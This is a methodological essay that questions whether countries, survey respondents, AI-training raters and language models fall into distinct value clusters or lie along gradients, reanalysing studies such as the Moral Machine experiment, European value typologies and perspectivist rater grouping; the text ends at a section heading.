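The borders between zones have changed over time and between studies. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020), using data from 1990 to 2014, found that a newer geopolitical division has replaced the former Iron Curtain as the cultural border within Europe. Real clusters can move, so a changed border doesn't prove that the old one was arbitrary, but the change is hard to explain if zones are based on permanent heritage.

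Other changes come from the researchers' choices. The model in *Exploring the Unknown* had separate zones for Islamic societies and Sub-Saharan Africa. To get enough data for the Islamic zone, Inglehart and Welzel split Nigeria and India into Islamic and non-Islamic samples and counted the Islamic ones as countries. The World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map (2020)* replaces the two zones with a single African-Islamic zone and has eight zones overall. GLOBE has ten, and Ronen and Shenkar's map has three nested levels, so the number of groups depends on how much similarity a reader requires within a group.

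Contact between countries could also blur the zones by making countries with different heritages more alike. In *Cross-National Interaction and Cultural Similarity*, Bonikowski (2010) built on Inglehart and Baker's work, using ten years of data on the attitudes of 19 national populations. He examined how current interactions between countries, as well as their history and development, affect how similar their populations are.

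Analysts could test the zones directly, since the World Values Survey publishes the country scores behind the map. They could compute the gap statistic, or test the scores against a null model without clusters, in which countries' values follow wealth and resemble their neighbours'. The debate seems to lack published tests of this kind. With around 100 countries, they would detect only fairly wide gaps, so a negative result would not rule out overlapping zones. A positive result would be the first good evidence that the zones are more than convenient divisions of a gradient.

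For now, national coherence is the best-supported claim, as long as it refers to averages and allows for exceptions such as Uganda and Zambia. The evidence for larger groupings is weaker, especially on where their borders lie and how many there are.

| Grouping | Broad zones | Exact borders | Number of zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inglehart-Welzel | supported on the traditional axis; mostly wealth on the survival axis | drawn by hand, and too fine for the accuracy of the predictions | changes between versions of the map |
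| Schwartz | plausible, because they resemble zones from other surveys | drawn on the plot, so weak evidence of gaps | no good evidence for a particular number |
| GLOBE | supported by the held-out data | fixed in advance, but the check can't detect gaps | ten was an assumption |
| Ronen and Shenkar | well supported for the Arab and Anglo clusters, weaker elsewhere | based on data, but a gradient could produce similar ones | depends on the level of similarity |

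## The three country clusters of the Moral Machine

Researchers drew the zones of the Inglehart-Welzel map by hand, but the Moral Machine's country clusters came from an algorithm. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used responses to a website's dilemmas about self-driving cars to divide 130 countries into three distinct "moral clusters", named Western, Eastern and Southern. Other researchers have since used these clusters to plan samples and to interpret language models. The paper's supplement reports several checks, but most would probably give similar results even if the countries lay along a gradient.

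### From dilemmas to clusters

Visitors to the website see a car whose brakes have failed. It will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor chooses which. A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six preferences, two for each: sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, women over men, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. The thirteenth is random. All 13 dilemmas also vary in whether the car has to swerve, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, which brings the total to nine preferences.

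The score for each preference is a difference between two probabilities. For age, it is

age score = P(visitor spares a group, if it is the younger one) − P(visitor spares a group, if it is the older one)

Each age dilemma sets a younger group against an older one, so the score equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of choices that spare the younger group. The worldwide score was 0.49, so about 75% of choices spared the younger group.

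Awad and colleagues kept the countries with at least 100 respondents, whose samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. They standardised the nine scores and built a tree of countries using Euclidean distance and Ward linkage. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and places with French ties. On average, Eastern countries had a weaker preference for sparing the young. Southern countries had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

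Some of the clusters' members are surprising given the clusters' names. The supplement also divides the countries into nine groups, which place Brazil with Poland and Russia, and Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Philippines with most of Spanish-speaking Latin America. The paper describes the Latin American countries as "cleanly separated" in their own subcluster, which slightly overstates the separation.

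### The checks in the supplement

To choose a linkage rule, Awad and colleagues compared Ward, complete and average linkage, with k-means as a benchmark. Ward linkage scored higher on the Calinski-Harabasz index than the other two rules for any number of groups below 20, but lower than k-means. This ranking is weak evidence about the countries, because the methods would probably rank in the same order on data without clusters. For a fixed number of groups, the index is higher when the spread within groups is lower, and Ward linkage and k-means are both designed to keep that spread low.

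Average linkage had the best silhouette scores for fewer than ten groups, a range that includes the paper's three. This may only reflect its tendency to split off outliers, which can raise the score. Awad and colleagues preferred Ward linkage because it did better overall. Reporting how much the three clusters change under the other methods would have been more useful. An adjusted Rand index near 1 between the Ward and k-means partitions, for example, would have supported their description of the pattern as "fairly robust".

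Neither score can compare three groups with a single group. Awad and colleagues chose three because the tree has three main branches at the top, not because of the scores.

For a comparison with outside information, they cut the tree into nine groups, to match nine zones on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They used two measures:

- Purity is the share of countries that belong to the most common zone in their group. It was 0.589, or 63 of 107 countries.
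- Maximum matching pairs each group with a different zone and counts only the countries that the two share. It was 0.542, or 58 of 107.

Both values were far higher than in 1,000 random assignments of countries to groups. For comparison, 12 countries drawn at random from nine equally large zones would have an average purity of about 0.27. Chance therefore can't explain the match, and countries with a shared heritage tend to have similar moral preferences.

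But random labels are the weakest null, and a gradient that follows geography would also outperform them. The check also applies to nine groups, one of which includes only one country on the map, Kenya. The supplement has no such comparison for the three clusters.

Awad and colleagues also argued that the clusters are valid because countries in the same cluster have more strongly correlated scores, and they noted that the three clusters occupy different parts of a principal component plot. Both arguments are circular because they rely on the same nine scores that formed the clusters.

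A more informative check tested the effect of language. Visitors can click to see a written description of each dilemma. When Awad and colleagues excluded responses from people who had seen the description, the three clusters remained, with some changes among the countries with French ties. Translated descriptions are therefore unlikely to have created the clusters. Spain's place in the Western cluster, apart from most other Spanish-speaking countries, is further evidence against a language effect. However, the check used a subset of the original data and the same clustering method, so it can't show whether the clusters would survive new respondents or a different linkage rule.

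### Sampling error in small countries

None of these checks deals with sampling error, which can be large in a country with about 100 respondents. If each of them completes one session, they answer 200 age dilemmas in total. With the worldwide preference, the standard error of the country's age score is

2 · √(p(1 − p) / n) = 2 · √(0.745 · 0.255 / 200) = 0.062

A country whose people had exactly the worldwide preference would therefore score between 0.37 and 0.61 in 95% of such samples. Actual country scores run from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so sampling error alone could put a small country almost anywhere in that range.

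The real standard error is probably larger than the formula gives. For 2.3 million respondents with two age dilemmas each, the formula gives 0.0004, but Awad and colleagues report 0.0008 for the whole world. One likely reason is that the formula treats a person's answers as independent.

The table repeats the calculation for six of the nine scores. The last column shows the width of the range that would contain 95% of samples of 100 people from the same country.

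| Preference for sparing | Approximate range across countries | Width of range | Width of 95% interval, 100 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| more lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| the young over the old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| the fit over the less fit | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0 to 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

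The range across countries is clearly wider than the interval for a single small country only for the preference for humans over pets. Standardising adds to the problem because it gives the preference for staying on course the same weight in the distance between countries as the preference for humans, even though it varies less than a quarter as much. For small countries, much of what the preference for staying on course adds to the distance is noise.

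The error shrinks as samples grow. A country needs about 3,800 respondents to bring the standard error of its age score down to 0.01, and the largest samples are far bigger. The differences between countries also can't all be noise, since Awad and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.50 across 87 countries between individualism and the preference for saving more lives. Sampling error is mainly a problem when assigning particular countries with few respondents to clusters.

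The same team's other data show how small samples can create apparent differences between countries. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three versions of the trolley problem, in which one death would save five workers from a runaway trolley. In Switch, a bystander diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one worker. Loop is similar, but the trolley stops only because it hits the worker. In Footbridge, the bystander pushes a large man in front of the trolley. The difference in approval between Switch and Loop varied a lot among countries with small samples, but hardly at all among those with large ones. The difference between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with large samples, so this variation is probably real.

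The individual answers behind the three clusters are public, so analysts could resample respondents within each country and count how often the country changes cluster. Resampling wouldn't correct for who visits the website, though. Most people who filled in its survey were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Some differences between countries may only reflect differences between their visitors.

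### Testing for gaps between the clusters

Awad and colleagues report neither a gap statistic nor a comparison with simulated countries that form no clusters. They do publish the correlations between the nine scores, which are enough to work out roughly what a single bell-shaped cloud of countries would look like. The first principal component accounts for about 27% of the variance. Cutting the cloud into three slices along that component would explain 81% of the component's variance, or about 22% of the total. With 130 countries, the Calinski-Harabasz index would then be

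(0.22 / 2) / (0.78 / 127) ≈ 18

A value of about 18 for three groups is therefore not evidence of clusters. With nine columns, the gap statistic's simple reference box starts to produce false groups at a share about half of the 27% here, so an analyst would have to use the aligned box.

The bell-shaped cloud also leaves out the resemblance between related countries. Awad and colleagues measured how far each country's nine scores are from those of the United States. This distance correlated at 0.49 with cultural distance from the United States in the World Values Survey, and at 0.58 with genetic distance, which reflects how long ago two populations separated. The link with genetic distance remained after they controlled for geographic distance. These results fit a gradient well, but clusters could also produce a steady rise in distance from one country. A fair null should reproduce the effects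 of both distance and ancestry.

Sampling error can hide real gaps between clusters, so it would be sensible to test only countries with several thousand respondents, although using fewer countries would weaken the test.

### A dispute over related countries

A dispute over the trolley data shows how much the relatedness of countries might matter. The 2020 paper linked the answers to relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. It proposed that people who can't easily replace their friends avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy, such as approving of a sacrifice. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with approval at 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge.

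Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson then reanalysed the data with a model that accounted for the geographic and linguistic distance between countries. Relational mobility no longer predicted approval in Switch and Loop, but it became a stronger predictor in Footbridge.

In *Reply to Claessens et al*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that this could be right. Every experiment they knew of in which approving of a sacrifice made people look worse had included Footbridge or a similar dilemma, and two studies that used only Switch had not found the effect. They added that some other, perhaps unmeasured, cultural variable would then have to explain why countries differ on Switch and Loop. They also described the two analyses as distant points in a "multiverse" of possible analyses.

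The new model differed from the old one in many ways, and it included countries with fewer than 200 participants, which the original paper had left out. We therefore can't attribute the loss of two associations to relatedness alone. But relatedness is a plausible reason, because Asian countries accounted for most of the original pattern. Among them, the correlation for Switch was 0.95, and the reported p-value of 0.004 implies that there were only six. Six countries in the same part of the world provide less evidence than six unrelated ones. The clusters have the same problem, because they count France and its overseas territories as separate units.

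### Later uses of the clusters

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs, Protzko and colleagues (2022) used the Eastern, Southern and Western clusters to test whether people everywhere object more to a sacrifice that requires physical force. They tested their hypotheses separately in each cluster, aiming for 1,000 participants per condition in each one. If one cluster had produced strong evidence against an effect, they would have concluded that the effect isn't universal.

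The study assigns countries to the same clusters as the Moral Machine, even where this is surprising, with Turkey in the South and Brazil in the West. As a result, 79% of the 5,333 Southern participants came from Turkey, Hungary, France, Slovakia and Czechia, and only 16% from Latin America. The grouping probably did little harm here, because people in all three clusters judged Switch more acceptable than Footbridge. If the Southern cluster had not shown this difference, readers might have taken that as a finding about Latin America, when it would mostly have described Turkey and parts of Europe.

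Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, compared language models with the three clusters. They had models answer 6,500 Moral Machine dilemmas in ten languages, and assigned each language to the cluster containing most of the countries where it is official. Portuguese was assigned to the Western cluster because Portugal, Brazil and Angola are in it and only Macau is not. Spanish was the only Southern language. They then grouped the languages by each model's scores, using Ward linkage, and found that no model reproduced the three clusters.

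They suggested that much of the Spanish training data may come from Spain, which is in the Western cluster, and warned that their grouping of languages might be noisy. Some of the trees were probably noise. For example, they described which languages were close together for MPT 30B-Chat, although that model's choices showed no clear moral preferences.

French shows why the models' failure is hard to interpret. Vida and colleagues counted French as a Western language, but France is in the Southern cluster. A model that answered in French exactly as people in France do would therefore have failed to match the expected Western cluster.

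## Types of people and groups of raters

The Moral Machine study grouped 130 countries, and a test on so few units can easily miss real gaps between groups. Surveys of individuals have tens of thousands of respondents, so distinct types of people should be much easier to detect if they exist. Researchers have proposed such types for Europeans, people worldwide and the raters whose labels train AI systems.

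### Value types among Europeans

Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013), in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, fitted a latent class model to answers to Schwartz's questionnaire from 33 countries. They found six classes, which differed both in how people ranked values and in how strongly they preferred some values to others. People in one class had hardly any strong preferences.

Later versions have five classes. *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values* (Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues, 2021; the first author is a different Schmidt) describes two of these versions. One covered 29 countries, and the other tested whether the classes stay the same across three rounds of the European Social Survey. Both models included an extra factor for response style, the tendency to rate everything high or low, which may partly explain the change from six classes to five.

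The team also found that the share of people in one of the five classes, "Growth values", rises with a country's economic development, and that this correlation is higher than for any single value. The higher correlation does not by itself support the class, because membership depends on several values at once. The class should instead be compared with a scale that combines the same values without dividing people into classes. In *Schwartz values in Europe* (2014), Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt themselves call the study of types and the study of variables complementary, which is a weaker claim than saying that Europeans fall into five distinct types.

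The number of classes is hard to defend. Schmidt and colleagues scored 41,293 respondents on the ten values and fitted models with 3 to 20 classes. BIC, which balances fit against complexity (lower is better), fell with each added class, from 672,092 to 403,762. Each class adds 11 parameters (ten averages and a weight), which incurs a penalty of 11 × ln 41,293 = 117 points. The twentieth class improved the fit by about 5,800 points, about fifty times the penalty, so the lowest BIC would have been at more than 20 classes.

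I​t is unlikely that Europe has more than 20 distinct kinds of people. A better explanation is that the model had to add classes to account for correlated values. Suppose all ten scores correlate at 0.5 within a single bell-shaped cloud. A model with one class and no correlations would then fit worse than the true model by

−41,293 · ln(0.5⁹ · 5.5) ≈ 187,000 points

where the expression in brackets is the determinant of the correlation matrix. Extra classes can recover much of this without any clusters in the data.

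Schmidt and colleagues chose eight classes on other grounds. One was the Davies-Bouldin score, which compares the spread within groups with the distance to the nearest other group and was best at eight classes. Another was a test of whether each additional class improves the fit. The ninth class was the first that didn't significantly improve it (p = 0.628), but the 11th and 12th did. None of the models had one or two classes, so the study couldn't have found that Europeans form a single group.

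The eight classes also overlap in content. With seven classes, the average scores of two of them correlated at more than 0.9, up from less than 0.7 with six. The values have nearly the same order in these two classes, which differ mainly in level or strength. We would expect this if the model had started dividing a continuous range into separate classes.

*Whose Values Support European Institutions?* is an example of a description that needs no borders. *Whose Values Support European Institutions?* treats each European as a combination of a few extreme types:

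person = a₁ · type₁ + a₂ · type₂ + … + aₖ · typeₖ

where, in the usual version of this method, the weights a are at least 0 and add up to 1. Someone can be 60% one type and 40% another. Most Europeans lean towards the conservative extremes, and people resembling every extreme live in every member state. The method still requires a choice of k, but nobody has to belong to a group.

### Five archetypes in the World Values Survey

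Zhang and colleagues assigned every respondent to a group. They took a stratified random sample of 20,000 from roughly 95,000 respondents, clustered it hierarchically and cut the tree into five archetypes. They then gave everyone else the archetype of the most similar person in the sample.

They chose five groups by inspecting the tree and "validated" the number with the silhouette. The method section and appendices give no silhouette values, so readers can't tell whether five groups scored well or only slightly better than four or six. Even a high value couldn't show that five groups are better than no grouping at all. A simple stability check would have been to cluster a second sample of 20,000 and compare the archetypes that the remaining 75,000 people receive from each sample, although people who vary along a gradient, without separate groups, could pass that check too.

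The scoring method may produce some of the archetypes. The World Values Survey questions weren't written to measure Schwartz's ten values, so Zhang and colleagues used five language models to label each question with the values it reflects. All five linked the question about the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity. These are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values, yet anyone who calls friends very important gets a higher score on both. Shared questions like this make the ten scores rise and fall together.

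The published formula also doesn't centre the scores, so some archetypes may mainly reflect how high people score overall. For example, the Quiet Conformist, with 24.4% of respondents, scores low on all ten values. Clustering the centred scores would show whether this archetype still appears.

Zhang and colleagues also explain differences between countries by the proportions of the archetypes in each. But these proportions would also differ if everyone lay on one continuum and countries had different averages. If scores in one country follow a bell curve and we split them at the mean, half the people are in the upper group. In a second country whose average is half a standard deviation higher, 69% are above the same cut.

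### How often types beat dimensions

Psychologists have spent decades testing whether people differ in kind or in degree, using a family of methods called taxometrics. One of these methods, MAXCOV, needs at least three measures of the same trait. The analyst sorts people by the first measure, cuts them into slices, and computes the covariance of the other two measures within each slice. If there are two types, and the measures are unrelated within each type, the covariance in a slice is

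p(1 − p) · D₁ · D₂

where p is the share of the slice that belongs to the first type, and D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the types on the two measures. At the ends of the scale nearly everyone belongs to the same type, so the covariance is close to 0. It peaks where the types mix evenly. With differences of two standard deviations, the peak is ¼ · 2 · 2 = 1. If people differ only by degree along a bell curve, the covariance is about the same in every slice.

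Real curves are messier, and skewed answers can create a rise at one end that looks like a small type. Since 2007, researchers have therefore been able to simulate two sets of comparison data, one with types and one with a dimension, both matched to the real data. They compute the same curve for each and compare the distances:

fit index = distance to dimensional curve / (distance to dimensional curve + distance to type curve)

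An index above 0.55 favours types, one below 0.45 favours a dimension, and values in between are ambiguous.

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) reviews 317 findings that used this index, from 183 articles. About 76% favoured a dimension, 17% favoured types and 8% were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40. The most plausible types, based on repeated findings, were six conditions, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder.

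Among 185 findings from older methods that didn't use the index, 58% favoured types. After Haslam and colleagues allowed for differences in topic, studies with the index were still 4.88 times as likely to favour a dimension. They conclude that many of the earlier types were spurious. As with the no-cluster nulls, researchers often stopped finding types once they compared their data with what data without types would look like.

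The meta-analysis has no separate category for values. The closest is probably "other individual differences", which includes religious fundamentalism and racist attitudes, and the evidence there clearly favoured dimensions over types. Taxometrics mainly tests whether people fall into two types or vary along one dimension, so it doesn't directly refute a typology with five types. Still, it would be surprising if values came in several discrete types when personality and most mental disorders don't seem to come in even two.

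Haslam and colleagues also warn that researchers can create types by mixing two very different samples, such as patients and students. Mixing countries in international surveys is less of a problem than it sounds. Even on sexuality, where 31% of the variance lies between countries, an equal mix of people from two countries would produce two peaks in the distribution only if the countries' averages differed by at least about three times the standard deviation of country averages.

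### Three groups of sexism raters

AI developers often ask several people to label the same text and then keep the majority's answer. Some researchers want to preserve the disagreement by finding groups of raters with different perspectives. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 348 raters of English tweets and 390 raters of Spanish ones.

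Mohammadi and colleagues gave each rater three scores: the share of tweets the rater called sexist (the yes-rate), how often the rater agreed with the majority, and label entropy, which measures how evenly the rater's labels split between yes and no. They then used k-means to group the raters by these scores. For English, three groups had the best silhouette score, 0.43. For Spanish, two groups had a higher silhouette score than three (0.465 against 0.349), but the researchers used three.

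They give practical reasons for using three Spanish groups. When they tried two, one group included raters who said yes anywhere from 7% to 89% of the time, and a single model can't imitate such different people. Three groups also matched the English design. This is a sensible way to construct groups for a purpose, but it isn't evidence that Spanish raters have three perspectives.

The groups fall in a clear order by yes-rate, which suggests a gradient from lenient raters to strict ones. We can calculate the overall mean and standard deviation of the yes-rates from the groups' reported sizes, averages and spreads. They are 0.42 and 0.16 for English and 0.48 and 0.15 for Spanish. The table shows the result, for each language, of cutting a single bell curve with this mean and standard deviation into three groups of the same sizes as the real ones.

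| Group | English, reported | English, one bell curve | Spanish, reported | Spanish, one bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest yes-rate | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Middle | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Highest yes-rate | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The match is very close, so averages of 0.22, 0.44 and 0.64 are no reason to believe in three kinds of rater. The yes-rates could still have more than one peak, because group averages can hide a gap between peaks. A histogram would be a better test.

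The choice of scores may have helped to produce the large middle group. Label entropy depends only on the yes-rate, as Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge, so the three scores contain only two separate pieces of information. Entropy is also nearly flat in the middle, staying between 0.93 and 1 for yes-rates from 35% to 65%, and falls quickly towards both ends. Adding it to the profile therefore brings moderate raters closer together and moves the others further away from them.

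When Mohammadi and colleagues removed the yes-rate and clustered on the other two scores, the new English groups matched the old ones fairly well (adjusted Rand index 0.71), but the Spanish groups hardly matched (0.14). The researchers see this as a reason to keep the yes-rate, since entropy can't distinguish a rater who says yes 20% of the time from one who says yes 80% of the time. That's a good reason, but the result also means that the Spanish groups depend heavily on one choice of score.

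A further problem is that raters saw different tweets. Each team of six labelled about 57 tweets that no other team saw. If the tweets were distributed at random and 42% were sexist, the share in a team's batch would vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.42 · 0.58 / 57) ≈ 0.065

Two identical raters in different teams would then typically differ by about 0.09 in their yes-rates.

The agreement rates suggest that this did affect the groups. In the English test set, the majority called 39% of tweets sexist. A rater who said yes to 22% of a batch with that share of sexist tweets would have to disagree with the majority on at least 17% of the batch. But raters in the lowest group disagreed on only 13.5%. Their batches therefore probably contained fewer sexist tweets than average, and some of these raters may be in the "lenient" group because of the tweets they read.

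Mohammadi and colleagues also found no significant association between the English groups and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. This is a reason not to use demographics as a substitute for labelling behaviour. The finding isn't evidence for groups over a gradient, since leniency could vary continuously and still have little to do with age or gender.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, approach the problem from the other direction and start with demographic groups. For each group they compute

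association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

They then shuffle the demographic details among the raters many times and count how often a random group scores as high. They are right to shuffle whole raters rather than single labels, because one person's labels aren't independent. The test isn't circular, since age and gender don't come from the labels. A significant result shows that, for instance, younger raters agree with each other more than with older ones. The two groups' labels may still overlap almost completely, so the result can't establish a cluster.

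### Raters who change their minds

People don't always give the same answer twice, especially to moral questions without an agreed answer. This inconsistency matters more when researchers sort people into groups than when they place them along a gradient.

Suppose each rater labels the same 57 tweets again and changes 15% of the labels, in either direction. About 8.6 labels change per rater, but most of the changes cancel out, so the number of yes labels typically changes by only √8.6 ≈ 2.9, which changes the yes-rate by 0.05. If the English yes-rates follow the single bell curve above, the first and second yes-rates correlate at about 0.95, so the yes-rate is very reliable. Even so, about 13% of raters move to a different group.

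If the groups were widely separated, few raters would change group on a retest. A retest is therefore a useful check on a grouping, and it's easy to run when the raters are still available. The analyst should report how many raters change group as well as how many labels change, because many raters can change group even when the correlation between the two rounds is high.

Researchers who model individuals face this problem too. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, predict each rater's answer to each question and note that a single correct answer exists only to the extent that the rater is self-consistent.

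### Why better prediction doesn't show separate groups

Sorensen and colleagues also test groups by how well the groups predict raters' answers. A language model reads some of a rater's answers and writes a short description of the values behind them. A second model uses this description to predict the rater's other answers. They measure the usable information in a description by how much it improves these predictions over knowing nothing about the rater.

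To form groups, they start with 100 of these descriptions and look for the two, four or eight that best predict raters' answers when each rater is assigned the one that fits them best. They then test the groups on new raters. This is better than most validations because they chose the descriptions without using either the new raters or the answers to be predicted.

On DICES, in which 160 people judged the safety of chatbot conversations, sorting raters into two groups kept 60% of the information in a rater's own earlier answers. On OpinionQA, a survey of about 10,000 Americans, it kept 51%. With eight groups, predictions on both datasets were about as good as with a separate description for each rater. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that perhaps most raters in these datasets fall into a few "modes".

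The results would be similar if raters varied along a gradient. The table shows how much of the variance in raters' positions the groups account for if those positions follow a single bell curve, and how much they account for if there are two real types whose members are all alike.

| Number of groups | Variance kept, one bell curve | Variance kept, two real types |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 100% |
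| 4 | 88% | 100% |
| 8 | 97% | 100% |

The figures of 60% and 51% are closer to the first column, though the comparison is rough because information and variance are different measures. The effect of adding groups also fits that column better. On all four large datasets in the study, prediction kept improving with more groups, whereas with only two uniform types it would have stopped improving at two. Types whose members differ from each other could also produce this pattern, so it is evidence against two uniform types but doesn't rule out looser clusters.

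The content of the groups also suggests gradients. One DICES description mentions a high tolerance for offensive language and the other a sensitivity to potential harm, which Sorensen and colleagues interpret as a difference in overall sensitivity to toxicity. The two OpinionQA groups largely separate liberals from conservatives. Americans' political views may well have a distribution with two peaks, but good predictions from a two-group model can't establish that.

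Prediction can also improve for reasons unrelated to perspectives. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, group raters by how often they agree on labels for sentiment, emotion and hate speech. They set the number of groups beforehand, based on the smallest number of raters who labelled any text, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties. This gave three groups for every dataset they clustered except one, which had five. The rule depends on how the researchers collected the labels, so it can't show how many perspectives there are. One dataset had only four raters, so two of its three groups had only one person each.

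Belay and colleagues trained a model for each group of raters and took a vote among the models' predictions. In 11 of 15 datasets, this predicted the majority label better than a vote among models of individual raters. For Nigerian Pidgin, which had 11 raters, the group models scored 51.4 out of 100 and the individual models 24.0. But one of those raters had supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676, and a model trained on so few examples will be weak. Belay and colleagues point out that grouping gives most of the models more data. Random groups of the same sizes would also do this, so comparing them with the original groups would show how much of the improvement comes from shared perspectives.

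### Training a model for each group

Groups of raters matter in practice when developers train models on them. Mohammadi and colleagues trained three language models, each to label tweets as a different group of raters would. One of their methods was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used tweets on which the groups disagreed. For each model, the preferred answer was its group's majority label and the rejected answer was the opposite label.

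This turned moderate differences into extreme ones. In the English experiment with a model from OpenAI, the model for the lowest group labeled 1.5% of tweets sexist, compared with 21.5% for its raters. The model for the highest group labeled 95.3% sexist, compared with 63.5% for its raters. The three models gave the same label to only 6% of tweets. The same thing happened in Spanish and with a second base model.

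This happened because the training examples contained only disagreements. A model trained only on tweets on which its group was stricter than the others learns to answer yes to everything. Adding tweets on which the groups agreed brought the yes-rates back to 22.8% and 55.0%. So dividing a gradient into groups can do harm even if everyone knows the borders are arbitrary. The trained models can differ from each other far more than the people they represent do, and clustering their answers would then produce clear groups.

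It's also unclear whether three models were needed. Mohammadi and colleagues compared them with untrained models, with prompts describing each group, and with a rule that always answers no. These comparisons don't include one model trained on everybody's labels, which is the case of a single group. They also don't include a continuous alternative, such as

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − s))

where s is how sexist a tweet seems to raters in general and t is the individual rater's threshold. This model has one number per rater and no groups. If it predicted labels as well as the three models do, the groups would add nothing beyond leniency. If the three models did better, for instance because strict raters object to particular kinds of tweet, that would be evidence of real differences in perspective, though still not of gaps.

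Other studies do include the single-group case. Sorensen and colleagues' baseline without rater information treats everybody as one group, and a model with only two groups does clearly better on DICES and OpinionQA. Belay and colleagues compare their groups with a model trained on the majority vote, which did worse on 11 of the 15 datasets. Both results show that raters differ in ways a single model misses. Neither study compares its groups with a model that gives each rater a position on a scale.

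### Opinion groups in Polis

Polis, a website for public consultations, clusters participants by their opinions. Participants submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. The software reduces the votes to two dimensions with principal component analysis, groups the participants with k-means, and uses the silhouette to choose the number of groups. The silhouette is defined only for two or more groups, so this method can't show that the participants form only one.

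In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. The software found two opinion groups. Participants submitted more than 1,100 statements but cast only about 34 votes each, so most of the table of votes was empty.

Sparse votes make people's positions uncertain. Suppose all participants have the same opinions and each has a 50% chance of agreeing with any statement. After 34 votes each, the share of statements they agree with would still vary between participants with a standard deviation of 0.5/√34 = 0.09. Participants also vote on different statements, and replacing the missing votes with each statement's average moves people with few votes towards the centre. Stretching their positions to compensate also amplifies the noise. To check the groups, an analyst could delete a random half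 of the votes, repeat the procedure and count how many participants change group.

The groups matter because Polis uses them to find consensus. It multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement, so a statement needs support in every group to rank highly. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%. Statement A has 80% support in both groups, while statement B has 95% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller. B has more support overall (88% compared with 80%), but A ranks higher because its product is 0.64 and B's is 0.57.

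| | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 0.80 | 0.80 · 0.80 = 0.64 |
| Statement B | 0.88 | 0.95 · 0.60 = 0.57 |

B wins if everybody counts as one group, but A wins if people are split into two. Giving a minority this much influence can be fair even if opinions form a gradient, because people at one end may otherwise lose every vote. But where the border between the groups is drawn then affects which principles a chatbot follows, and the data can't justify drawing it at one point on a gradient rather than another.

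## Groups of language models

Some researchers apply the clustering methods used for countries and raters to language models, and report groups of models with similar values. Models are unusual units to cluster because a study rarely has more than about a hundred of them, many are successive versions of one another, and their answers can change with the order of the options or the wording of a question.

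### How a model gets a value profile

The simplest way to measure a language model's values is to ask it questions. Rahman and Salam had each model choose one of ten answers to every dilemma and counted the choices. Other researchers ask for a rating, for example from −1 (always wrong) to +1 (always justifiable).

Researchers can also read a model's answer from its probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe the usual procedure: show the model a survey question with lettered options, and compare the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the next token. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large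 Language Models*, compared whole sentences instead. For divorce in Japan, one of their scores would be

score = log P(In Japan, divorce is ethical) − log P(In Japan, divorce is unethical)

They averaged such differences over five pairs of moral terms, such as "right" and "wrong".

These methods can give different results. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday situations from 75 countries and named the country. Llama-3.1-8B chose the locally customary behaviour 75.6% of the time when it had two options, but recommended it in only 58.2% of its open-ended answers. A grouping based on multiple-choice answers may therefore not describe how the models give advice.

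A survey normally gets one set of answers from each person, but a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times. Zhang and colleagues put 242 questions to each of 106 models, pairing every question with 625 background descriptions, for about 150,000 queries per model. This makes each model's average very precise for those prompts, but the sample is still only 106 models. Those models come from far fewer developers, so they are not 106 independent cases.

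### The tree in CCD-Bench

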